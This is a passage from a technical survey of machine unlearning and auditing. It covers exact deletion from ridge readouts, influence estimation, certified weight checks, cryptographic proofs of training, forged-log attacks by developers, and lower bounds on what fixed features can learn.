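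Later methods tried to recover the lost accuracy. In 2023, Dukler and colleagues replaced separate shards with a shard graph, so that each model could also learn from a few neighbouring shards. This improves accuracy, but a deletion then affects several models. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* divides the data into a permanent core set and user data that may be deleted. The network is pretrained on the core set, and the user data train only a linearised version of it around the pretrained weights. An iterative solver estimates how a deletion should change the trained model, and added noise hides any remaining trace of the deleted data. A ridge readout with a few hundred features needs neither noise nor shards, but it can only combine its features linearly.

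### Storing sums by region

Tavory and colleagues look for a model that is more flexible than a linear readout but still allows deletion by subtraction. They set aside a random 0.5% of the training examples and use them to train a small base classifier on frozen features. They divide the feature space into regions and, for each region, store the number of training examples that fall in it and the sum of the base classifier's errors on them. To classify a new input, the system looks up its region and corrects the base classifier's output by a multiple of the average error there.

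Suppose a region contains three examples, and the base classifier's errors on them are 2, 4 and 9. The region stores a sum of 15 and a count of 3, so its average is 5. Deleting the last example leaves a sum of 6 and a count of 2, so the average becomes 3.

A second set of regions corrects the errors that remain after the first correction. This complicates deletion, because changing a first-level average changes the remaining error of every example in that region. The system therefore also counts how many examples each pair of regions shares. Suppose a second-level region contains two examples with errors 4 and 9, both from a first-level region with an average error of 5. The sum of their remaining errors is 13 − 2 × 5 = 3. Deleting the example with error 9 lowers the first-level average to 3, so the sum becomes 4 − 1 × 3 = 1. In tests on nine data sets, Tavory and colleagues deleted 100 examples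 by subtraction and got predictions bit-for-bit identical to those from rebuilt sums.

Deleting a member of the 0.5% set, however, changes the base classifier and therefore every stored error, so the whole system has to be rebuilt. On Jigsaw, a set of 1.4 million online comments, the average deletion took 0.2 seconds with rebuilds included, against 109 seconds for SISA. This 483-fold speed-up was the largest, and the smallest was 4-fold. On HIGGS, a physics data set with 11 million examples, the average was 17.6 seconds, but almost all of that comes from the one deletion in 200 that triggers a rebuild of nearly an hour. Tavory and colleagues propose running several copies with different 0.5% sets, so that the others can stay in use while one is being rebuilt.

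The design has two versions, which differ in what they can delete exactly. The first draws the regions using all the training inputs but not their labels. It can delete a label exactly, which is enough when someone retracts a diagnosis or a rating but the input may stay. The input still affects the shape of the regions. The second version draws the regions using only the 0.5% set, so it can delete the input exactly as well.

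Across 15 data sets, the label-only version came within 2 percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11. It trailed SISA by 15.6 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and by 10.7 points on Covertype, where individual regions mixed many classes. The version that deletes whole examples was less accurate than the label-only version on all 15 data sets, with a median gap of 5.3 points.

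This affects the comparison with the ridge regression readout that Tavory and colleagues fitted to the same frozen text features on two data sets, AG News (news topics) and SST-2 (film review sentiment).

| Data set | Ridge, deletes whole examples | Regions, delete labels only | Regions, delete whole examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.5% | 89.9% | 84.6% |
| SST-2 | 83.7% | 85.4% | 79.8% |

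Ridge regression does slightly worse than the label-only version. Over five data splits per task, the difference is barely significant on AG News (p = 0.048) and not significant on SST-2 (p = 0.121). But ridge regression gives the stronger guarantee, and among methods that delete whole examples, it beats the others by 4.8 points on AG News and 3.9 on SST-2. On these two tasks, then, the extra flexibility doesn't make up for drawing the regions from so little data.

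### Influence through the choice of settings

Tavory and colleagues had good reason to keep deletable examples out of the regions. They drew regions for 162,770 face photographs, removed 100 at random and redrew the regions. Every remaining photograph received a different code. If they had kept the old regions and only subtracted the 100 photographs from the sums, the regions would still have depended on those photographs.

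Subtracting deleted data from a ridge readout's sums likewise does not remove any effect the data had on the choice of λ, and this effect can be large. In the three-example readout, suppose the developer chooses between λ = 1 and λ = 9 by fitting the second and third examples and testing on the first. With λ = 9 the weight is 22/22 = 1, which predicts the first example exactly, so the developer fits all three examples with λ = 9.

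Someone then asks the developer to delete the third example. Subtracting its contribution from S and G gives a weight of 5/14, about 0.36. But if the third example had never been there, the developer would have fitted only the second and tested on the first. For a target of 1, the prediction would have been 0.80 with λ = 1 and 0.31 with λ = 9, so the developer would have chosen λ = 1, and the final weight would have been 5/6, about 0.83. The subtraction is exact for a fixed λ, but the deleted example still cuts the weight by more than half because it led the developer to choose λ = 9.

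Data can also influence the model through the choice of random seed. If a developer draws 20 random backbones and keeps the one with the best validation score, the features depend on the validation examples. Deleting one example out of thousands will rarely change which backbone is kept, but deleting all of one hospital's records might. The theorem of Quan and colleagues doesn't cover this, since it takes both λ and the backbone as given.

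One remedy is to choose the settings using public data or other records that nobody can ask to delete. Another, which Tavory and colleagues use for their regions, is to tune the settings on the 0.5% set and rebuild everything if any record in that set is deleted. They do not apply this rule to their ridge baseline, whose λ they choose using a split of the full training set.

Ridge regression also lets a developer choose λ again after every deletion without going back to the records. The squared error of a readout on any group of examples depends only on that group's S, G and sum of squared targets. A developer who divides the data into five parts and stores these sums for each part can therefore fit W on four parts and compute its error on the fifth for any λ. To delete an example, the developer subtracts its contribution from the sums for its part and runs the comparison again. The result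 is exact if the division into parts didn't depend on the deleted data. This method doesn't work for choosing λ by classification accuracy, which can't be computed from the sums.

### Tracing influence in fully trained networks

Freezing the backbone to get exact answers makes sense only if good answers are unavailable for networks trained end to end, as they were for years. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Basu and colleagues which found that the accuracy of influence functions in deep networks depended on depth, width and regularisation, and that the estimates often failed to predict the result of retraining. Fan and colleagues' unlearning method avoids this problem by treating the network as a fixed backbone and computing influence only in the last layer, where the problem is convex. The scores are quick to compute but leave out any effect the examples had on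 the earlier layers. Fan and colleagues use them only to decide how strongly to unlearn each example, for which a rough ranking may be enough.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made the estimates far more accurate with two changes. It fixes all the randomness in training, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that each data set produces exactly one model. It then computes a metagradient, the derivative of the trained model's output with respect to the weight that training gave to each example. The program goes backwards through the whole training run. At each step it reloads the model as it was at that point and works out how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the step and, through it, the final output. Storing every intermediate model would take too much memory, so the program keeps a few and recomputes the rest. The technique comes from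 *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses on test examples with the predicted ones. They scored the match by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order. For a small image network trained on a random 99% of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96, while earlier methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance.

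A more recent replication supports these results for fine-tuning but is less favourable for training from scratch. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retrained each model on 300 random subsets. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both removal levels. Influence can therefore be almost as predictable in the full network as in a readout when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on a small data set. This result covers only the fine-tuning data, much as a readout's guarantees cover only the data used to train it.

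The computed influences still only approximate the effect of deletion, although these papers describe them as exact. The derivative is exact, but it describes a tiny change in an example's weight, and deletion is a large change. That is why influence functions gave 0.28 instead of 0.70 for the third example in the three-example readout. In a large data set, most examples have much less leverage, so the error is smaller, but it grows with the amount of data deleted. The derivative also treats a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences. Random subsets are a lenient test of this assumption. Gunn (2026) points out in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that the assumption can fail badly for deliberately chosen deletions or for many closely related examples, such as the works of one artist.

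Metagradients also work only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth and must be modified first. One workaround is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but this ignores the influence of earlier data.

The clearest remaining difference is the amount of computing required. Explaining each test output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, whereas in a ridge readout one factorisation gives the exact effect of deleting any single example on every output. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computing by measuring combinations of test outputs instead of individual outputs. With a tenth as many backward passes as outputs, the correlation for 1% deletions fell to 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the stories. A developer interested in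 a single measure can avoid repeating the computation for many outputs. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses MAGIC to estimate how each recorded robot trajectory affects one score, the robot's performance in its target setting.

Gunn writes that no existing method can reach arbitrary accuracy for real AI training, and proposes one that could if training is stable in a particular sense. The method adds terms for pairs of examples, triples and so on to the first derivative. Because a large data set has too many pairs to store a number for each, the method repeats the training run many times, each time tracking how the model would respond to a different random change in the example weights, and stores the results. Someone can later choose a set of deletions and a question about the model, and the method combines the stored results into a prediction. Unlike MAGIC, it doesn't require the question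 in advance. The proof requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly enough.

So far, the evidence for that condition comes from microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to produce names. Gunn made its training smoother, deleted all 18 names containing the letter x and predicted the loss on the name "max". Including second- and third-order terms gave better predictions than using the first derivative alone. The experiment used 500 random changes, but the constants in the proof require about 60,000 repetitions of the training run for an error parameter of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

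## Checking that a released readout is the one the data imply

An auditor could check a released readout by refitting it and comparing the weights. If the training objective is convex, the auditor can use less computation by measuring the objective's slope at the released weights, because that slope limits how far they can be from the optimum.

### From slope to distance

After the deletion in the three-example readout, the objective is (1 − w)² + (2 − 2w)² + w² = 6w² − 10w + 5. Its gradient is 12w − 10, which is zero at the optimum, 5/6, and increases by 12 for each unit increase in w. Suppose a developer releases the weight 0.84. The gradient there is 0.08, so the weight must be 0.08/12, or 0.0067, from the optimum. The auditor can find this true error without solving for the optimum.

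The general rule uses a constant μ, above zero, that is no larger than the curvature of the objective in any direction. Moving away from the optimum W* then changes the gradient by at least μ times the distance. Since the gradient at W* is zero, any released weights V satisfy

‖V − W*‖ ≤ ‖∇J(V)‖ / μ

A ridge penalty of λ‖W‖² adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, so an auditor can always use μ = 2λ without analysing the data. This gives a looser bound. In the example, 2λ is 2 and the bound becomes 0.04, six times the true error.

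For a ridge readout with 768 features and 10 outputs, computing the gradient from S and G takes about 6 million multiplications, roughly 1% of the work of solving for the weights. The saving matters more for logistic loss, where training takes many passes over the data and computing the gradient takes one. In the logistic version of the example, one Newton step gave a weight of −0.667, where the gradient is 0.090. The penalty alone contributes a curvature of 1, so the weight must be within 0.090 of the optimum, and its true error is 0.048.

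With several features, the bound can be much looser because the curvature differs between directions. Suppose the curvature is 200 along one feature and 2 along another. A readout that is off by 0.01 along the first feature has a gradient of 2, and dividing by the smaller curvature gives a bound of 1, a hundred times the true error. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the bound on classifiers updated by CEU, a published method for removing links from graph data. The median true error was 8.9% of the size of the retrained weights, and the median bound was 14.1%. Both were far above the 0.1% tolerance they had set in advance, although CEU's guarantee is probabilistic and doesn't cover that kind of closeness.

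A zero gradient means much less in a network trained end to end. The loss for the earlier two-layer model, (1 − w²)², has zero slope at its local maximum as well as at its two minima. Certified deletion in such networks relies on noisy fine-tuning on the retain set, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The resulting guarantee compares the probabilities of possible models, so inspecting one set of weights can't confirm it.

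### When the stored sums drift

The gradient check is reliable only if the sums it uses are accurate. A service that deletes records by subtraction keeps rounded copies of S and G, and every deletion adds a little rounding error. The service can therefore solve its stored equation exactly and still release the wrong readout. Suppose, with greatly exaggerated rounding, that the stored S in the example has drifted from 5 to 5.05. The service solves 6.05w = 5, gets 0.826 and finds no remaining error in the equation, but the correct weight is 0.833.

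Zhao and colleagues built a checker for this problem. It keeps a proven limit on the error in each stored sum and raises that limit at every deletion by the largest rounding error the deletion could have caused. In the example, if the error in S is at most 0.05, the released weight misses the exact equation by at most 0.05 × 0.826 = 0.0413. The exact value of S + λ is at least 6, so the weight is within 0.0069 of the optimum, and this bound again equals the true error.

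With many features, the checker keeps an approximate inverse P of the exact matrix A = S + λI. Let Δ = W* − V be the error in the released weights. Since AW* = G,

Δ = (I − PA)Δ + P(G − AV)

If I − PA has size at most δ, with δ below 1, and the last term has size at most ρ, then ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ/(1 − δ). After each deletion, the checker updates P with the Sherman–Morrison formula and adds the new rounding error to its bounds. This takes on the order of d² operations, compared with d³ to rebuild P. The checker rounds all the bounds up and rebuilds P if the denominator in the formula gets too close to zero.

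In a stress test on frozen features, Zhao and colleagues produced 9,000 readouts from sums stored in single precision. Of these, 7,293 were within 0.1% of the retrained weights, 1,703 were not, and four were undecided. A check against the stored equation passed all 1,703 bad readouts. The new checker rejected them all, but at first it certified only 4,838 of the good ones, about two thirds. Factorising the stored matrix afresh took longer but raised that share to 99.97%. With sums in double precision, all 9,000 readouts were good and the checker certified every one, so storing more digits is the simplest remedy. On a separate set of 14,000 readouts, the checker's error bound was never below the true error, and it was within about 1% of it for 95% of readouts.

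The largest test used a safety classifier with 3,073 features from a frozen language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The requirement applied to outputs instead of weights, and the typical difference from the retrained readout's outputs had to stay below 0.001 on 3,000 inputs fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues compared several checks on the same 21 readouts, taken from sequences of 1,000 deletions.

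| Check | Readouts certified | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Error recomputed from retained records, worst-case direction | 0 of 21 | 5.2 s |
| New factorisation at each release | 21 of 21 | 2.6 s |
| Factorisation updated at each deletion | 21 of 21 | 2.5 s |
| Carried limits, worst-case direction | 0 of 21 | 0.8 s |
| Carried limits, estimated direction | 21 of 21 | 1.1 s |

The checks that failed assumed the error in the weights pointed in the direction that would change the outputs most. The successful version of the carried limits instead estimates the error as P(G − AV), computes its effect on the 3,000 outputs, and assumes the worst case only for the remaining uncertainty. For high-dimensional readouts, the plain bound on distance may therefore be valid but too loose to use.

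Carrying the limits forward also takes computation at every deletion. Overall, it takes less time than a new factorisation at each release only if the service checks more than about 22 readouts per 1,000 deletions.

The same bounds can certify individual decisions. If C bounds the error in the weights, the score for an input with features φ can change by at most ‖φ‖C, so a score further than that from zero keeps its sign. The bounds certified about 95% of the classifier's decisions, and 99.96% agreed with retraining.

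A readout can also fail the check because of its file format. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, keeps too few digits for any readout stored in it to meet the tolerance. A readout stored in FP16, which takes up the same space, could meet it.

### Proving the computation to an outsider

Zhao and colleagues designed their checker for a service whose operators trust its records. An outsider needs to know three things, and convexity helps only with the first: whether the weights are optimal for the given features and targets, whether the developer ran the computation it described, and whether that computation used the declared data.

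An outsider who can see the features and targets can verify the readout by checking the gradient. But hospitals and banks usually can't show their records to an auditor, and developers may want to keep their weights secret.

Cryptographic proofs can avoid this problem. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the weights, which are short fingerprints that it cannot later match to anything else. It then computes a zero-knowledge proof that the stated training algorithm produces the committed weights from the committed data. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the data or the weights.

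The difficulty is the computing needed to make the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to account for every intermediate value and redo the training in exact arithmetic on large integers, which graphics processors handle poorly. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it can run on an 80-gigabyte processor only by working through one layer at a time.

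Most early proofs of training covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives figures for a logistic regression system by Garg and colleagues. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) reports timings for linear, logistic and very small neural models with one general-purpose proof tool. For deep networks, the table below includes Kaizen and VeriLoRA. Kaizen is a system for image networks, and its proving time comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). VeriLoRA proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a frozen language model.

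| Model | Training proved | Scale | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Garg and colleagues) | One pass over the data | 262,144 records, 1,024 features | 72 seconds, including training |
| Linear regression (Eisenhofer and colleagues) | Three passes | 100 records, 10 features | 4 min 33 s |
| Logistic regression (Eisenhofer and colleagues) | Three passes | 100 records, 10 features | 5 min 8 s |
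| Network with 4 hidden neurons (Eisenhofer and colleagues) | Three passes | 100 records, 10 features | 24 min 16 s |
| Image network (Kaizen) | One step | 10 million weights | About 15 min |
| Language models (VeriLoRA) | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 min |

The systems run on different hardware and offer different levels of security, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to make their proofs fast, which helps explain why their proof for 100 records took longer than Garg and colleagues' proof for 262,144. Garg and colleagues' proof is 350 megabytes, compared with 1.36 megabytes for Kaizen's. The times for deep networks are for single training steps. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take 34 to 69 hours, and each step takes about a thousand times longer to prove than to run. Another fine-tuning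 system that Xia and colleagues list needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors.

The systems in the table all prove the steps of gradient descent, so none takes full advantage of convexity. Such a proof can be valid even if training stopped well short of the optimum. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that when a training problem has a unique optimum, both proving and checking can take less work. For a ridge readout, the developer could prove that S and G follow from the committed features and targets, and that (S + λI)W equals G to within a stated tolerance. The developer would not need to prove how it found W.

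However, it would need to show that the features came from the frozen backbone, unless the auditor can recompute them. Showing this may take most of the time. DeepProve, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues review, proves up to 174 tokens (word fragments) per minute for GPT-2, a small language model. At that rate, a training set of 100,000 texts with 100 tokens each would take about 40 days. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one processor, which would cut this to a little over two days.

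Liang and colleagues prove how well a trained language model performs, rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tune the weights to the test. Proving the model's loss on 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. But many models can reach the same loss, so the proof doesn't show which data trained this one. Proving that the gradient of a ridge readout is zero on the committed data would be more informative, because only one set of weights makes it zero.

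### Showing which data went in

Proof that a readout is optimal for the retained data does not show that the developer trained it without the deleted data. In the three-example readout, the weight after deleting (3, 6) is 5/6. Keeping all three examples and adding a fourth, (3, −1), gives S = 23 and G = 20, so the weight is 20/24, which is also 5/6. The two targets at feature 3 average 2.5, which is what the readout predicts there, so together they don't change the weight. An auditor who sees only the weight can't tell whether (3, 6) was deleted or is still in use with another example offsetting its effect.

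In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that if a neural network could get the same weights from training with or without the deleted record, the same model counts as both unlearned and not unlearned. A developer could then claim to have deleted the record without changing the model. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, so an audit has to examine that procedure.

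A developer can forge a training log to hide that a model was trained on a deleted record. The log lists the model's weights at each step and the batch of examples used to reach the next one, and a verifier repeats some steps to see whether they match. Because results differ slightly between machines, the verifier has to allow a small error. Thudi and colleagues show how a developer can exploit this allowance by replacing each logged batch that contains the deleted record with another batch that moves the weights almost identically.

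Such batches exist because each step follows the average gradient of its batch. If gradients for single examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples lies more than ε from its mean with probability at most σ²/(bε²). Large batches drawn from the same source therefore produce nearly the same step, whichever examples they contain. Thudi and colleagues tried random replacement batches on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and kept the batch whose step came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step differed from the recorded weights by only about 10⁻⁶. The developer has the real log, so it has to forge only the steps that used the deleted record.

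This might not fool a careful verifier. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the differences that ordinary hardware causes and found that the errors from known forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the allowed error by such measurements would catch those forgeries. Where training is reproducible bit for bit, as in the OPEN-1B run described earlier, the verifier can reject any error. Suliman and colleagues also conjecture that, if every example must be valid, finding a different batch with exactly the same gradient may be infeasible even for logistic regression. The readout above is easy to forge because a regression target can be any number. Exact counterweights would be much harder to find if class labels were fixed and features had to come from real inputs.

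Commitments make such substitutions harder by fixing the data in advance. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the server publishes fingerprints of the model and of two lists, one of training records and one of deleted records. To delete a record, the server moves its entry from the training list to the deleted list, updates the model, and proves that it did both correctly and that the lists don't overlap. The person who requested the deletion also gets a proof that the record is on the deleted list, which takes less than a second to make or check. Proving the retraining took 4 minutes 58 seconds for 10 deletions from 100 records. The requester, or someone acting for them, also has to keep checking later updates, because the server could otherwise put the record back.

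*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends the idea with a proof that fails if the developer swaps in a record that the declared rules exclude, or skips or reorders an update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another extension, ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the value of any function of the data, such as the number of records from one source, and receive it with a separate proof.

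All of this depends on the developer making an honest commitment. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a proof of training as showing that the developer knows some data set that yields the committed model. Such a proof does not show that the records are genuine or complete. Thudi and colleagues point out that even with verified computation, a developer could train on a record, work out a substitute that gives the same result, and then run the verified computation on that instead. They suggest controlling where the data come from, for example by limiting which sources a developer may use.

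A dishonest server can also delete a record and add the same content again under a new user's name. The guarantee given by Eisenhofer and colleagues does not cover this attack. They suggest publishing fingerprints of all added data in a public log so that anyone can spot a copy. However, the copy might also belong to an honest user who has the same data.

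## Theorems on what fixed features cannot learn cheaply

A convex readout can never be more accurate than the best linear combination of its features. If no combination approximates the target well, an auditor can only confirm that the readout is the best of the poor approximations available. The accuracy lost by fixing the features therefore depends on how many are needed to approximate a target they weren't adapted to. This number is known fairly precisely for random features.

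### How many random features are enough

Suppose the target function f is an average of random features:

f(x) = E[g(w) σ(w·x)]

Here w is a random weight vector, σ is the activation function (the non-linear step in a neuron), and g(w) is the weight that each possible feature has in the average. If we draw r features and give the i-th one the readout weight g(wᵢ)/r, the output at any input is the mean of r independent random numbers with expected value f(x). Its typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, so halving the error takes four times as many features. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that with high probability the largest error over all inputs of length up to 1 is at most a constant times C/√r, where C is the largest value of |g|.

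However, C can be enormous. With a suitable activation function, every polynomial is an average of this kind, but for polynomials of degree k in d variables, the paper's bound on C contains the factor (12d)^(2k²). Even for degree 2 and 10 variables, this factor is about 4 × 10¹⁶. The C actually needed may be much smaller, since this is only an upper bound.

Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, give upper and lower bounds that nearly match. Their features are random ReLUs, neurons that compute max(0, w·x + b) with random w and b. The targets are functions on the cube [−1, 1]^d that change by at most L when the input moves by one unit. "Enough" means that, with 90% probability over the draw of features, some linear combination has a root-mean-square error of at most ε on uniformly distributed inputs. For the hardest such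 function, the required number r satisfies, up to a constant factor,

log r ≈ min{ (L²/ε²) log(dε²/L² + 2), d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2) }

If the ratio L/ε stays fixed while d grows, r grows only as a power of d, but the exponent is proportional to L²/ε², so halving the allowed error roughly quadruples it. If L/ε grows as fast as √d, r grows exponentially in d. With 10,000 input dimensions and the unknown constant set to 1, a ratio of 2 gives about 4 × 10¹³ features and a ratio of 10 gives about 10²⁰⁰. The constant could change these figures greatly, but they illustrate how quickly r grows as the target gets steeper or the allowed error gets smaller.

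### A counting argument with parities

Hsu and colleagues prove their lower bound with a counting argument that is easiest to follow with parities. Here the input is 100 random bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A parity of three bits is their product, such as x₂x₅x₉. The three bits can be chosen in 161,700 ways, and the designer of the backbone has to fix p features without knowing which three the target uses.

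Any two of these parities are uncorrelated. In their product, every shared bit is squared, which gives 1, so it drops out. At least one unshared bit remains, and since it is +1 or −1 with equal probability regardless of the others, the product averages zero. Each parity has a mean square of 1, so the parities are 161,700 perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the space of functions on 100 bits.

The linear combinations of p features form a space of at most p dimensions. Choose perpendicular functions e₁, …, e_q of length 1 that span it, with q ≤ p. The share of a parity χ's variance that the best readout captures is

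E[χe₁]² + … + E[χe_q]²

When we add up these shares over all 161,700 parities, each function eⱼ contributes at most 1 to the total, because the squares of a vector's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. The total is therefore at most p, and the average share is at most p/161,700. With 10,000 features, a readout captures on average at most about 6% of the variance.

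For example, three bits have three two-bit parities: x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. The single feature (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃)/√2 captures half the variance of each of the first two and none of the third. These shares add up to 1, so the average is 1/3. Another single feature could divide this total differently but couldn't increase it.

The bound applies to every set of features, random or carefully designed, and to readout weights of any size. Capturing 90% of the variance on average takes at least 145,530 features. For parities of ten bits out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible targets, and the requirement grows accordingly. By contrast, three ReLU neurons that receive the right three bits are enough. If s is the sum of those bits, then

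−1 + max(0, s + 3) − 2 max(0, s + 1) + 2 max(0, s − 1)

equals their product in all eight cases.

Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, generalise the argument to functions that are only nearly uncorrelated. They also show that a similar limit applies to the number of training examples. For a ridge readout, this follows from the equation (S + λI)W = G, which rearranges to

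W = (1/λ) Σφeᵀ

where e is now an example's residual. The weights are a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so a readout trained on m examples can produce only combinations of m functions. Those functions depend on the training inputs, which carry no information about which parity is the target. A ridge readout trained on 10,000 examples therefore also captures at most about 6% on average, even if it has millions of features. Simply testing all 161,700 parities would almost always identify the right one from 30 examples, because each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates.

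This limit on examples comes from the ridge penalty, not from convexity. Kamath and colleagues point out that penalizing the absolute sizes of the weights, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights, can be much more powerful. With this penalty and all 161,700 products as features, a readout could identify the right product from few examples. Its training problem is still convex and, with squared error, still depends on the data only through S and G. But unlike ridge, it has no closed-form solution, and S would have about 26 billion entries.

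The parity argument is less informative about computing time. Training a network with only three useful neurons still requires finding the right three bits, and because the parities are uncorrelated, a wrong guess gives no information about the right answer. Kamath and colleagues express their bound through the statistical query dimension, which counts nearly uncorrelated functions in a class. The same quantity limits learners that access the data only through noisy averages, a common model of gradient descent. So under uniform inputs, a class that needs many fixed features can also be slow to learn by gradient descent.

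The argument also concerns squared error, whereas a classifier only needs its output to have the right sign. A score can do that almost everywhere and still fit the targets badly because its size varies widely. Kamath and colleagues explain that similar bounds for classification are hard to prove because a bound that grew faster than every power of the input size, for an explicitly defined class, would settle a long-standing question about how large certain two-layer circuits must be. For now, the strongest general limits apply to the objective that a ridge readout minimises, not directly to its classification accuracy.

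### A single steep neuron

Parities are artificial, so Yehudai and Shamir studied one of the simplest targets in deep learning, a single ReLU neuron max(0, w·x + b) with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions.

The first case is a linear target w·x, where w has length 1, and features that are random linear projections of x. Linear combinations of r features can only produce weight vectors in a random r-dimensional subspace, which on average captures a fraction r/d of w's squared length, where d is the dimension of x. If r is at most d/2, the mean squared error is at least 1/4 with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows. So even to match a function that a single trained neuron could compute, the readout needs a number of random features proportional to d.

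For the ReLU neuron the requirement is exponential. Let w have length d³ and choose a suitable b. If a readout on r random features has a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then

r × (largest readout weight) ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c above zero. Either the number of features or the size of the weights has to grow exponentially. The result covers random networks of any depth. In its most general form, it covers almost any features drawn from a distribution fixed in advance, although it then guarantees only that at least one such neuron is hard to fit.

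The proof uses zigzag waves instead of parities. Each wave varies along one direction and is a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons that share that direction but have different offsets. A wave in a random direction is almost uncorrelated with any function chosen beforehand, so features fixed in advance can't fit it with small weights. If they could fit every neuron in the wave with small weights, they could also fit the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they can't fit this way.

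Kamath and colleagues proved, as Yehudai and Shamir had conjectured, that some neuron of this kind requires a number of features exponential in d, even with arbitrarily large weights. But Yehudai and Shamir cite proofs that gradient-based training can learn a single ReLU neuron from Gaussian inputs, though these proofs usually omit the offset b.

The neuron in these theorems is extremely steep for the accuracy required. At d = 100, w has length one million, so w·x typically varies by about a million, while the allowed root-mean-square error is only 0.14. The theorems are consistent with the bounds of Hsu and colleagues, under which polynomially many random features are enough for a neuron with w of length 1 at any fixed accuracy. The theorems therefore show failure only for targets that change very sharply relative to the permitted error.

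### A gap that holds for every input distribution

Proofs that learned features save computation used to assume a particular input distribution, such as uniform bits or Gaussian vectors, so the advantage might have depended on these convenient inputs. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether a linear model can also learn everything that gradient descent on an ordinary neural network can learn under any input distribution. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, showed that the answer to a formal version of this question is no.

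That version uses dimension complexity to measure how many fixed features are needed. For a class of functions that label inputs +1 or −1, this is the smallest number p of fixed features that can represent the whole class, meaning that each function has readout weights that give the correct sign on every possible input. For example, one such class contains all functions that label a number +1 if it lies strictly between two endpoints a and b, and −1 if it lies outside them. The three features 1, x and x² are enough for this class, because (x − a)(b − x) is positive exactly between the endpoints and expands into a linear combination of those features.

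Barzilai's class consists of disjunctions of conjunctions. The input has m blocks of m² bits each. Each block has its own rule that requires certain bits to be on and others off, and the label is +1 if at least one block satisfies its rule. An alarm that sounds when any of m machines shows its own fault pattern would be one such function. The learner knows which bits belong to each block but doesn't know the rules.

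Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, had already used this class to answer a related question about learners that rely on noisy averages. Patel also proves in a few lines that representing the class takes many fixed features. The proof uses a table of labels with a row for each input and a column for each of a suitable set of functions in the class. If p features can represent the class, then the table of readout scores has the same signs as the table of labels and a rank of at most p. Razborov and Sherstov proved in 2010 that any table with these signs has a rank of at least 2^(cm) for some constant c above zero, so p must be at least 2^(cm).

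For the learned features, Barzilai uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each connected to a single block. The network receives every bit together with its negation. Training has two stages:

1. The hidden layer takes one gradient step on a batch of examples, using only the sign of each gradient, so each weight moves by 1 in either direction or stays put. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds random noise to each neuron's offset, separately for each example.
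2. The hidden layer then stays fixed, and gradient descent trains the readout on fresh examples with logistic loss.

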